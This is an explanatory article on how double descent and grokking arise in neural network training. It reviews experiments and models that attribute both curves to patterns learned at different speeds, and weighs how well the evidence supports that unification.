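# The relationship between double descent and grokking in neural network training

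## What are double descent and grokking, and why might they be connected?

Double descent and grokking are patterns in neural network training in which performance on new data improves at a stage where classical statistics gives no reason to expect it. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network gets larger or trains for longer. In grokking, a network answers its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones, then gets the new ones right much later, sometimes after a thousand times more training. Researchers found the two patterns in different settings and at first studied them separately. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) sets out a 2022 proposal that both have the same cause.

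### Training, testing and overfitting

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training usually starts from random values and changes them in small steps, each chosen to reduce the network's error on a set of examples with known answers. The learning rate sets the size of these steps. An epoch is one pass through the whole set of examples.

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training, and a network generalizes well if its test error is low. Researchers also track the loss, a graded measure that penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Loss can therefore change a lot while accuracy, the share of right answers, stays the same.

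A network overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training examples and so does worse on new data. In the textbook picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains capacity. It first falls because the model can capture more of the real patterns, then rises because the model starts fitting accidental ones. Two remedies are early stopping, which ends training when test error is lowest, and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training.

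The interpolation threshold is the model size or training time at which a network first fits its training data almost perfectly. Label noise means wrong labels that experimenters deliberately add to part of the training data. A network can fit these labels only by memorizing them, so label noise makes overfitting more harmful and easier to see.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), though physicists had described similar curves decades earlier. In their clearest experiment, they trained only the second layer of a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, leaving the first layer's weights at their random initial values. As they added units ("features") to the first layer, test error followed the familiar U-shaped curve, falling and then rising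 to a peak at 10,000 features, one for each training example. At that size, the network fitted every training digit but had no predictive ability. With still more features, test error fell below the lowest point of the U.

Belkin and colleagues explain the peak by the size of the fitted coefficients. At the threshold, the model has barely enough freedom to fit every example, and doing so takes very large coefficients, which make the function swing wildly between data points. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and their procedure picked the fit with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother.

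They reported a similar curve for an ordinary two-layer network in which training adjusted both layers. According to *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026), however, the second descent in that curve begins exactly where the original experiment changed how it set the initial weights, and may be an artifact of that change. The same study still found double descent with random features, and also in networks trained on CIFAR photographs with one initialization scheme throughout.

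Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) studied modern networks in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained versions of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, at many widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 15% label noise and 4,000 epochs for each. Test error peaked at about the width where the network could just fit its training data, which is model-wise double descent. They then held the size fixed and followed test error through training, this time with 20% label noise. In a large network, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again, which is epoch-wise double descent. In a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, it fell and then rose, and in a small network that never fitted the data, it kept falling. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that in another family of networks, too, only those past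 the interpolation threshold showed epoch-wise double descent.

To cover both cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity as the largest number of training examples on which a given training procedure can bring average training error close to zero (in practice, to 10% or less). Enlarging the network or training it for longer raises its effective complexity. They hypothesized that raising effective complexity can increase test error when it is close to the actual number of training examples, but reduces test error when it is well below or well above that number.

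Label noise strongly affects double descent. With correct labels, the model-wise peak for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau. Some model-wise peaks remained without noise, for instance on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but every case of epoch-wise double descent in the paper's summary of experiments involved added noise. Early stopping also usually removes double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such standard practices may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale.

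### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of arithmetic. One table contained 9,312 equations for division modulo 97, a clock arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96. The input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in it showed that 5 is next to 6. The network trained on a random half of the equations and was tested on the rest.

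Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the data barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near 1,000,000. Power and colleagues left out weight decay in this run to show how late generalization can begin. They used it in most of their other experiments. Of all the changes they tried, weight decay improved generalization the most, more than halving the data needed compared with most alternatives.

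The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In a related task, combining permutations of five objects, networks trained on 25–30% of the table took 40–50% more steps to generalize for each further 1% of the data withheld. With plentiful data, the training and test curves rise almost together, so there is little grokking. *Omnigrok* (2022) also reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although the delays were less dramatic and the setup was slightly non-standard.

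### How the two compare

| | Epoch-wise double descent | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Usual plot | Test error against training time | Training and test accuracy against training time, on a logarithmic scale |
| When generalization comes | Partly before the interpolation threshold; the second improvement starts near it | Almost all of it long after the threshold |
| Must test performance get worse first? | Yes, by definition | No: accuracy can stay at chance and then climb |
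| Typical data | Images with label noise | Small arithmetic tables with correct labels |

The third row depends on which metric one plots. In the division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell, which Power and colleagues call a double descent of the loss. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) treats this pattern as a typical sign of grokking. So some of the visual difference arises because researchers usually plot accuracy for grokking and error or loss for double descent.

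Power and colleagues nevertheless thought that grokking "might be distinct" from double descent, mainly because of its timing. In double descent, the second improvement begins around the interpolation threshold, whereas in some of their runs it came tens of thousands of epochs after training loss had become very small. They also saw no dip in accuracy, although Davies, Langosco and Krueger later pointed out a small early bump in the same setting. The timing is a serious objection to effective model complexity as an explanation of grokking. If all that matters is whether the network can fit its training set, the hypothesis doesn't explain why a network that did so within 1,000 steps should stay at chance on unseen data for another 100,000. It is a weaker objection to an explanation based on how fast a network learns different things, since a slow enough process could finish at any time.

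### Learning speeds before the unification proposal

By 2022 three groups had explained epoch-wise double descent in just those terms. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, began with linear regression, where one can write the test error down almost exactly. Apart from a constant, it is a sum with one term for each input feature:

U(t) = s²θ²(1 − ηs²)²ᵗ + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ)²

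Here t is the number of training steps, s² the variance of the feature, θ its true coefficient, η the step size, σ² the variance of the noise in the labels and n the number of examples. The first part is signal the model has yet to learn, which shrinks with training, and the second is noise the model has fitted, which grows. Each feature therefore has its own U-shaped curve, and the product ηs² determines how soon that curve reaches its lowest point.

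In their example, one feature has s = 1 and θ = 1.5, and the other has s = 0.15 and θ = 10. Both contribute the same error at the start (s²θ² = 2.25), but the model learns the second about 44 times more slowly. The first feature's error reaches its minimum and starts to rise while the second's is still high, so their sum falls, rises and falls again. Giving the slow feature a larger step size lines up the two minima and removes the bump.

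Heckel and Yilmaz then tried the same remedy on real networks, using CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned much faster than the layers before it. A smaller step size for that layer removed the double descent and lowered the best test error reached during training. In ResNet18, smaller steps for the later half of the layers also removed it. They concluded that epoch-wise double descent has a different cause from the model-wise kind, contrary to the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues. Their linear analysis supports this conclusion. It assumes far more examples than features, so the model can never fit noisy labels perfectly, and its test error can fall twice without any interpolation threshold.

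Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, derived the double descent curve in a teacher-student model, in which one linear model (the teacher) generates the labels and another (the student) learns from them. Some features are 100 times stronger than others, and the student learns the strong ones much faster. Its test error is (1 + Q − 2R)/2, where R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's and Q measures how large they are. Early in training, R rises and error falls. Then the student overfits the fast features, so Q grows and error rises. Finally, the student learns the slow features, which raises R again and lowers error. If the gap in strength is 100,000-fold, the student effectively never learns the slow features, and the result is ordinary overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues suggested that grokking might be a case in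 which the fast features bring training error to zero and the student learns the slow ones only after a very large number of epochs, but they left this for future work.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, assumed that label noise affects mainly the fast features and leaves the slow ones clean. To test this, they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images with the finer detail removed, keeping only the 100 largest principal components, the broad patterns that account for 90% of the variation between images. The double descent vanished, but test error got worse, as one would expect if the deleted features were slow to learn and useful. They also tried speeding up learning in the readout, the network's final linear layer. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, then replaced the readout's weights with an approximation of the values that endless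 training would give. This removed the double descent at every noise level, and test error stayed the same or improved. They also found no epoch-wise double descent below about 2.5% label noise, which effective model complexity does not predict.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) reports the corresponding result for grokking. It studies a simplified network with two parts. An embedding turns each symbol into a list of numbers, and a decoder computes the answer from the sum of two embeddings. The network needs orderly embeddings to generalize. In ordinary addition, for instance, they become evenly spaced along a line. Liu and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rates for the two parts. With a fast decoder and a slow embedding, the network memorized the training set. It generalized soonest when the embedding learned faster than the decoder, "but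 not too much". They also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, restraining its decoder with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The transformer then generalized in under 1,000 steps, and the grokking disappeared. The paper remarks in passing that grokking resembles epoch-wise double descent.

### What the parallel is worth

The experiments of Heckel and Yilmaz and of Liu and colleagues are similar. In both, the later part of the network learned quickly and the earlier part slowly. Bringing the two speeds closer together removed the double descent bump in the first case and the grokking delay in the second. This is what one would expect if a mismatch in learning speeds produces both.

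This is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Almost any process with a fast part and a slow part will change shape when their relative speed changes, whatever those parts are. The double descent studies also changed the final layer's speed in opposite directions. Heckel and Yilmaz slowed it down, while Stephenson and Lee in effect moved it straight to the end of its training, and both removed the bump. Linear models may also miss part of the effect, since *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) identifies a possible contributor that appears only once a model has a second layer.

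A shared cause would also have to explain some differences. Epoch-wise double descent in image networks seems to need wrong labels, but grokking happens without them. Pezeshki and colleagues found that moderate weight decay kept the network from learning the slow features and so prevented the second descent, whereas Power and colleagues found that weight decay helped networks generalize. None of these studies applied one intervention to both phenomena in the same network, which would have been a more direct test.

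## How can fast-learned and slow-learned patterns produce both curves?

Davies and colleagues take the idea of different learning speeds from the earlier work on double descent and add that training favors some solutions over others. They use "pattern" to mean one mechanism by which a network classifies inputs; a network might memorize some examples and apply a rule of thumb to others. Their Claim 1 is that grokking, like epoch-wise double descent, occurs when a network first learns fast patterns that generalize poorly, but training ultimately favors slower patterns that generalize well.

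### Three patterns

The account uses three patterns. The network learns a heuristic fastest, which generalizes well but may work for only some of the examples. Somewhat later, it learns an overfitting pattern, such as memorization, which generalizes poorly. It learns a slow-generalizing pattern last. This pattern generalizes well and is preferred, meaning that it determines how the network treats new inputs wherever it applies.

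Together, these three patterns can produce double descent. The heuristic lowers test error. The overfitting pattern then brings training error to zero but replaces some of the heuristic's correct predictions on new inputs, so test error rises. Once the network learns the slow pattern, that pattern overrides the other two and test error falls again.

Grokking occurs instead when the heuristic doesn't help on test data and the slow pattern is enough to predict every test example correctly. Test accuracy then doesn't rise before the network overfits, so overfitting has no early gain to reverse. Test accuracy stays low until the network learns the slow pattern, then rises to 100%.

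### The formulas

The predictiveness of pattern i, written pᵢ(t), is the probability that the pattern classifies a training example correctly at time t. Davies and colleagues give it an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ)))

Here γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the pattern's maximum predictiveness. The midpoint bᵢ is the time when its predictiveness reaches half that maximum, and αᵢ sets how steeply it rises around then.

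The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The model treats the patterns as independent, so one can multiply their chances of failure. With three patterns:

training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Test accuracy needs one more number for each pattern. This is gᵢ, the probability that the pattern gives the right answer when the network applies it to a new input. The formula is:

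test accuracy = Σ P(A) × G(A), summed over every possible set A of patterns

P(A) is the probability that the patterns in A, and no others, succeed on a training example. It is the product of pᵢ for each pattern in A and (1 − pⱼ) for each pattern outside it. G(A) is the average of gᵢ over the patterns in A, unless A contains the preferred pattern, in which case G(A) is that pattern's g.

An appendix to the paper pictures each pattern as covering a region of possible inputs. When several patterns cover the same new input, a randomly chosen one handles it, which is why the formula takes an average. A preferred pattern handles every new input in its region, even those that other patterns also cover.

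Whether the model classifies an example correctly depends on whether the example is in the training set or the test set. This is artificial, as Davies and colleagues acknowledge, because a real network's answer depends only on the input and the weights. They include the distinction as a simple way to represent a network that has overfitted and therefore does better on its training examples.

### An illustration with numbers

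This illustration uses values that do not come from the paper. It assumes that the heuristic generalizes with probability 0.9, the overfitting pattern with probability 0 and the slow pattern with probability 1. It also assumes that each pattern reaches its maximum before the next one starts. An example that no pattern handles counts as wrong, so chance performance appears as an accuracy of 0.

For double descent, set the maximum predictiveness of the three patterns to 0.6, 1 and 0.5.

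1. With only the heuristic in place, test accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Training accuracy is 0.6.
2. The overfitting pattern raises training accuracy to 1. It now shares the heuristic's 60% of examples, where the average generalization drops to (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. On the other 40% it works alone and generalizes with probability 0. Test accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27.
3. The slow pattern takes over half of the examples and gets all of them right, which contributes 0.5. The other half stay as they were and contribute 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135. Test accuracy rises to 0.635.

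Changing the three maximums to 0, 1 and 1, with everything else the same, produces grokking. Test accuracy goes 0, 0, 1, while training accuracy reaches 1 at the second stage. Values in between give mixtures of the two shapes. With 0.1, 1 and 1, for example, test accuracy rises slightly early on, dips, and then recovers fully.

| Maximum predictiveness (heuristic, overfitting, slow) | Test accuracy after heuristic | After overfitting pattern | After slow pattern, preferred | After slow pattern, no preference |
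|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.635 | 0.425 |
| 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column shows that a difference in speed alone does not explain both curves. Without a preference, the grokking curve stops at 0.5, because the overfitting pattern still applies to every example and handles half of the new ones. The double descent curve still dips and partly recovers, but it no longer climbs above its first peak. The preference matters most for explaining grokking, because networks that grok often reach nearly perfect test accuracy.

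In this model, the speed at which patterns are learned affects their order, which determines the shape of the curve, while the other settings determine where it ends. If the slow pattern came before the overfitting one, test accuracy in the first row would go 0.54, 0.77, 0.635, which is ordinary overfitting. In the last row, test accuracy would reach 1 at the same moment as training accuracy. The final values would be the same as before.

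### The early bump in modular division

If grokking and double descent lie on one scale, a grokking run might also contain a small heuristic. Davies and colleagues found one in division modulo 97, the task on which Power and colleagues had reported grokking. Early in training, the network learns that 0 divided by anything is 0. This rule is quick to learn and always correct, and test accuracy briefly rises above chance.

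The bump is hard to see on an ordinary plot because accuracy rose only from roughly 1% to roughly 2%. At the peak, the network got 96 test examples right. That is what one would expect from a test set of half the table, or 4,656 equations. The network would correctly answer the roughly 48 equations with 0 as the dividend and get about 48 more by guessing on the rest.

Accuracy on the remaining equations then fell below chance. Davies and colleagues think this is probably because, for any given dividend or divisor, the answers in the training set and the test set are negatively correlated. For example, dividing 5 by each of the numbers from 1 to 96 gives 96 different answers. If 5/1 = 5 is in the training set, no test equation starting with 5 can have the answer 5. A network that has memorized which answers go with 5 will tend to give one of them for a new equation starting with 5, which is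 always wrong, so it does worse than random guessing.

This is a success for the account, which explains a feature of the grokking curve that Power and colleagues had not remarked on. But the experiment only partly matches the model. In the model, test accuracy dips because the overfitting pattern interferes on examples that the heuristic had been getting right. In the experiment, the reported fall is on the other examples, where the network had only been guessing. The explanation for that fall depends on a peculiarity of division tables, so it would not apply to photographs with wrong labels.

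### What the model assumes

The model's main weakness is that it assumes most of what we would like to explain. Each pattern has four adjustable numbers (γ, α, b and g), so three patterns have twelve, and one must also choose which pattern to prefer. Davies and colleagues show that some settings produce the double descent and grokking curves, but they do not measure the twelve numbers in a trained network and then predict its curve.

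The formulas are flexible enough to produce curves other than the two they were meant to explain. For example, if the preferred slow pattern generalizes with probability 0 instead of 1, the model describes a network that does well on new data at first and gets worse very late in training. Claim 1 rules this out, but only by stating that the slow patterns are the ones that generalize well.

The length of the grokking delay is also an assumption. For test accuracy to stay flat for a long time and then rise, the slow pattern must have a late midpoint b. The value of b is chosen to match the delay, so the model cannot explain why a network needs 100,000 steps rather than 2,000.

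The model also doesn't explain why weight decay can block the second descent yet speeds up grokking. Davies and colleagues speculate that in grokking, weight decay hinders memorization and so speeds up learning of the better solution. That may be right, but the model doesn't include weight decay. One could represent each result by changing the numbers for a different pattern.

Quintin Pope raised a more general version of this objection in *QAPR 5: grokking is maybe not that big a deal?*, a 2023 review of grokking papers on the forum LessWrong. Pope doubted that differences in learning speed explain anything, because they leave open why some patterns are faster to learn than others and what makes memorizing easier or harder than generalizing. He compared this to saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature to fall.

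One of the paper's authors replied that the framing was meant to treat grokking and double descent as the same thing, just as "objects fall" generalizes "bricks fall" and "rocks fall". The author added that the paper made no grand claims about explaining everything.

The reply seems fair, given what the paper set out to do. A classification can be valuable before anyone knows the mechanism, especially if it suggests new experiments, and this one suggested that grokking should also appear as networks get larger. But the reply concedes Pope's main point. If the speeds and the preference are inputs, the model shows that the two phenomena can be described in the same way, but not that they have the same cause.

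### Can the speeds be derived?

Later theoretical work tries to derive fast and slow learning from the training process itself. Borkar (2025), in *A dynamic view of some anomalous phenomena in SGD*, starts from a theorem by Tim Austin. Roughly, if a function has very many variables and does not change too sharply, it depends mostly on a few of them. Borkar applies this to the loss of a large network as a function of its weights, and writes the loss as f(x, εy). The loss depends strongly on the weights in x and only weakly on those in y, because ε is small.

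A single learning rate then produces two learning speeds. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. The effect of y is multiplied by ε, so if ε is 0.001, the effective step size for y is a thousand times smaller than for x.

Borkar divides training into three periods:

- At the start, x moves quickly towards the best values it can take for the current y, while y hardly changes. The loss falls.
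- At the end, x has settled and merely keeps up with y, which slowly improves. The loss falls again.
- In between, the changes in x and y are of similar size, and neither dominates. Here the loss may rise, as in double descent, or stay flat, which Borkar identifies with grokking.

The argument for the middle period relies on noise. SGD estimates the effect of each weight from a sample of the data, so its steps are partly random. Borkar describes the loss as a narrow valley, steep across (the x direction) and gently sloping along its floor (the y direction). Random steps keep pushing x up the sides, and until x settles, this jitter can outweigh the slow progress along the floor. Borkar notes that the argument is not a theorem, partly because it bounds the average squared error over many runs, which does not determine what happens in any single run. This may also be why the middle period varies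 so much and is sometimes absent.

This derives a difference in speed but misses much of what defines the two phenomena. Borkar's introduction distinguishes training error from test error, but the analysis tracks only the expected loss. A flat stretch in that loss is a pause in learning, whereas in grokking the network has already fitted its training data and only its performance on new data is stuck. The analysis includes no pattern that works on the training set but fails elsewhere, and it doesn't imply that the slow weights are the ones that help with new data. Borkar even allows that they might be spurious, in which case one would want to stop training early. Double descent also doesn't require noise in the training steps, since the linear formula of Heckel and Yilmaz produces it without any.

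In *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, Amir (2026) does treat training and test performance separately, and proves that a difference in learning speed can make the delay between them arbitrarily long. The proof uses a small linear model whose features stay fixed during training. Its training error splits into independent components, called spectral modes, each of which shrinks at its own constant rate. These rates are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the kernel, which is computed from the features and the training inputs, so the rates are less arbitrary than the speeds in the pattern model.

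The example has a fast mode with rate κ₁ and a slow mode with rate κ₂. If F and S are the sizes of their errors at the start, then:

training loss = ½(F²e^(−2κ₁t) + S²e^(−2κ₂t))

test loss = ½c²S²e^(−2κ₂t)

The constant c sets the scale of the test output. The fast mode appears only in the training loss, so learning it does not improve test performance. If F is much larger than S, the network can remove most of its training loss by learning the fast mode alone. As κ₂ approaches zero, the time before the test loss falls grows in proportion to 1/κ₂, while the time to reach a low training loss barely changes.

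For example, let F = 1, S = 0.1, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.001. Training loss drops from about 0.5 to 0.01 by time 2.3. Test loss takes until about time 2,300, a thousand times as long, to fall to 1% of its starting value.

Amir acknowledges limits to this result. The theorem requires a threshold for "low training loss" loose enough for the network to meet before it learns the slow mode, so at that point the network has not fitted its training data exactly. In the numbers above, half of the remaining training loss at time 2.3 comes from the slow mode. Test loss also declines smoothly from the start, with no sudden improvement.

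A second theorem shows that a sudden jump in accuracy is compatible with gradual learning. Amir keeps the same training process but now uses the model to sort test inputs into two classes, so only the sign of its output matters. The outputs drift slowly from the wrong sign to the right one, and nearly all of them cross zero at about the same time, (log 2)/κ₂. As κ₂ shrinks, this moment comes later, and the interval over which accuracy goes from 0 to 100% shrinks towards zero. In Amir's example, test loss has already fallen by about three quarters when accuracy starts to rise.

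Amir had to design the test task to get this result. Test accuracy starts at 0%, rather than the 50% expected by chance with two classes, because the initial outputs have the wrong sign for every test input. Test loss never rises in Amir's task, but it does in the division run of Power and colleagues. That rise suggests that what the network learned early was harmful on new data, whereas Amir's fast mode has no effect on test loss. The linear formula of Heckel and Yilmaz does include a harmful part, but that part comes from label noise, and the division table has none. So neither formula accounts for the whole grokking curve.

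Amir's theorems show that a long delay can occur without weight decay, a separate preference, or any change in a network's features. The slow mode is the one that generalizes in this model because the test output was designed to depend on it. More generally, Amir proves that one cannot always tell from training alone whether or when a network will generalize, and that the same training run can succeed on one distribution of test inputs and fail on another. Even a complete theory of learning speeds would therefore need a separate explanation of why the patterns a network learns slowly are the ones that work on new data.

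## Does enlarging the model have the same effect as training it longer?

The pattern model describes one network as it trains, but many of the best-known double descent curves compare networks of different sizes. Davies and colleagues extend their account to these curves with Claim 2, which says that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. A larger network would then resemble a smaller one trained for longer. The smallest networks would learn only a heuristic, larger ones would also memorize, and the largest would learn the slow pattern. Effective model complexity also treats size and training time as interchangeable, but Davies and colleagues do not commit to a particular measure of capacity.

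If Claim 2 is right, grokking should also appear model-wise. As networks get larger, training accuracy should become perfect at a much smaller size than test accuracy does.

### Grokking across model sizes

To test this, Davies and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. They varied the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers represent each symbol and also sets the network's width. As width increased, training accuracy rose first, and test accuracy caught up only at larger widths. Test loss fell at first, rose steeply around the width at which networks began to fit the training set, and then fell quickly. When test loss is plotted against both width and training time, it shows the same fall, rise and fall along either axis. The double descent is faint in test accuracy.

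This was the first demonstration of model-wise grokking, but it covers only one task. Each point on the plot is a single network, and the curves are smoothed, so the exact position and sharpness of the jumps are uncertain.

The plot also has two possible readings. Larger networks might go through the same stages as smaller ones, only faster. After 400,000 steps, a medium-sized network would then have memorized the training set but not yet generalized, while a larger one would have done both. In that case, enlarging the network would be like training it for longer, and model-wise grokking would be a by-product of ordinary grokking. Alternatively, size might change the end result of training, so that some networks would never generalize however long they trained.

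### Why training might favor the general rule

The pattern model assumes, without explanation, that training favors the slow pattern. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In their account, a network that groks contains two kinds of circuit, which are parts of the network that carry out a computation. One kind memorizes training examples, and the other applies a general rule.

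A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Once it gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the right answer's logit, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights. Together, these two pressures favor the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Grokking occurs when the network learns the memorizing circuit sooner but the generalizing circuit is more efficient. Training then gradually shifts weight norm from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

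The amount of training data determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorizing circuit must store each new example, while a rule for addition handles new examples without changing. Varma and colleagues therefore expected memorization to be more efficient for very small training sets and the rule to be more efficient above a critical dataset size. To test this, they trained transformers on addition modulo 113. As the training set grew, networks that could only memorize, because their labels were random, needed larger weights to reach the same logits, but networks that had learned the rule did not.

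The theory also led to two new predictions:

- **Ungrokking.** A network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on too little data. When Varma and colleagues tried this, test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero once the training set was small enough. The drop came at the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as they had predicted.
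- **Semi-grokking.** Close to the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six clearly settled at middling test accuracy after a delay.

These results make the preference for the general rule measurable, but they don't explain why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn. The theory also relies on weight decay, and grokking can occur without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favor efficient circuits, though more weakly.

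### Two curves and four regimes

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied how this competition changes with model size by varying the hidden size (width) of one-layer transformers. As the width changed, two quantities moved in opposite directions.

Huang and colleagues measured memorization capacity by giving random labels to all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and counting how many each network could learn. Larger networks learned more. The critical dataset size fell as networks grew. A network with hidden size 64 reached near-perfect accuracy on held-out examples with 3,000 training examples, whereas one with hidden size 32 needed 4,000.

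Comparing the training set with these two quantities gives four regimes:

| Regime | Training set compared with memorization capacity | Training set compared with critical size | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Larger | Any | Memorizes some examples, then starts to generalize while training accuracy is still rising |
| Ungrokking | Smaller | Smaller | Memorizes everything and does not generalize |
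| Semi-grokking | Smaller | About equal | Memorizes everything, then partly generalizes |
| Grokking | Smaller | Larger | Memorizes everything, then generalizes almost perfectly |

Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" more broadly than Varma and colleagues do, since it includes networks that never generalized in the first place.

To see how double descent follows, keep a small training set fixed and enlarge the network:

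1. The smallest networks cannot memorize the whole training set. Learning some of the rule is the only way to lower their loss further, and at first larger networks do this better. Accuracy on new examples rises.
2. Memorization capacity then overtakes the size of the training set, while the critical dataset size is still above it. The network can now memorize everything, and memorizing is also the more efficient solution. Accuracy on new examples falls.
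3. In still larger networks, the critical dataset size drops to the size of the training set and then below it. The network semi-groks and then groks, so accuracy rises again.

With a large training set, the second step does not happen, because the critical dataset size falls below the number of training examples before the network is big enough to memorize them all. As the network grows, it goes straight from progression to grokking, and accuracy keeps rising. The point where the two curves cross separates the two cases.

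Huang and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with hidden sizes from 4 to 100, training 11 networks from different random starts for each setting. With 2,600 examples, accuracy on new examples rose as hidden size increased, dropped to zero at sizes 24 to 40, and then partly recovered. None of the networks in this range was large enough to grok fully. With 3,000 examples, accuracy only dipped at sizes 28 to 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it didn't dip at all. Model-wise grokking also appeared with the smaller training sets and disappeared with the larger ones.

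This double descent occurs without any wrong labels, so it is closer to the usual grokking setting than most image experiments are. But the prediction is not fully independent of the data, because Huang and colleagues had estimated the critical dataset size from accuracy on the same task, at hidden sizes 32 to 64 and with 2,000 to 4,000 examples. These settings overlap with the ones that show the dip.

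For a better test, Huang and colleagues used a harder rule, (a + b)² modulo 113. They reasoned that it would raise the critical dataset size without changing memorization capacity, and so deepen the dip. With 3,000 examples, accuracy on new examples fell to zero at hidden size 24, whereas ordinary addition had shown only a mild dip at slightly larger sizes.

### Two reasons to generalize

In this account, the two rises in accuracy as the network gets larger have different causes. A very small network generalizes because it can't memorize any more examples and can lower its training loss further only by learning some of the rule. A large network generalizes after memorizing all its training data, because the rule needs smaller weights than memorization does.

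The difference shows in the weight norm, which rose in networks with hidden size 8 as they began to generalize but fell in networks with hidden size 64, when both were trained on 3,000 examples. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports the same fall in a simpler type of network, across 14 grokking runs with a clear delay before generalization. In those runs, the weight norm at generalization was typically 42% of its value at the end of memorization.

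Having two causes is compatible with the pattern model, but the early gains do not match. In that model, the heuristic is learned before memorization, whereas in the smallest networks of Huang and colleagues, generalization comes after partial memorization and varies a lot between random starts. This looks more like a slowly learned pattern that emerges because the network is too small to memorize more of the data.

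The ungrokking regime is a bigger problem for Claim 2. If memorization is the more efficient solution for a network with hidden size 32 and 2,600 examples, longer training should leave it memorizing, but enlarging it should help it generalize, so size and time would have different effects. This is hard to confirm because networks near the critical size can take a very long time to settle. Varma and colleagues saw some networks stay at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and guessed that others would have improved with more training. Huang and colleagues described the duality between size and time as a hypothesis that still needed empirical verification.

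### A shared signature

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, looked for a common feature in the functions that networks learn. They approximated each small step of training by a linear change, so that they could write a trained network's prediction for an input x as a weighted sum of the training labels, plus a term from the initial weights:

prediction for x ≈ s₁(x)y₁ + s₂(x)y₂ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ + initial term

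Their number of effective parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights sᵢ(x)², averaged over a set of inputs. A network that gave every label the same weight, 1/n, would have one effective parameter, while one that copied a single label would have n. A higher number means the network does less averaging and so has learned a more complex function.

Jeffares and colleagues calculated this number separately for training inputs and test inputs. For model-wise double descent, they trained networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The number for training inputs kept rising with width, but the number for test inputs fell once the networks passed the interpolation threshold. Past that point, wider networks used a more complex function to fit the training labels but behaved more simply on new images.

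In grokking, the two numbers also moved apart over time as test error continued to improve. Jeffares and colleagues found this both on handwritten digits, in a setting where the weight norm is known to shrink, and on a polynomial regression task where it is known to grow. Changes that delayed generalization also delayed the separation. Grokking therefore does not require a falling weight norm, although the norm does fall during grokking in the addition experiments.

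This shared signature is useful because one can calculate it without the test labels. It also shows that a network with more parameters doesn't necessarily behave in a more complex way on new data. But it describes the result of learning without identifying the cause. A network that fits its training labels closely and still generalizes has to treat training and test inputs somewhat differently, whatever the mechanism. The double descent and grokking experiments also used different tasks, so they don't show that enlarging a network takes it through the same stages as training it longer.

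### Do the two curves hold elsewhere?

Huang and colleagues studied only arithmetic tasks, and one of their two curves seems to reverse for text. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to classify film reviews, making the initial weights ten times larger than usual to induce grokking. Larger networks needed more data to generalize well.

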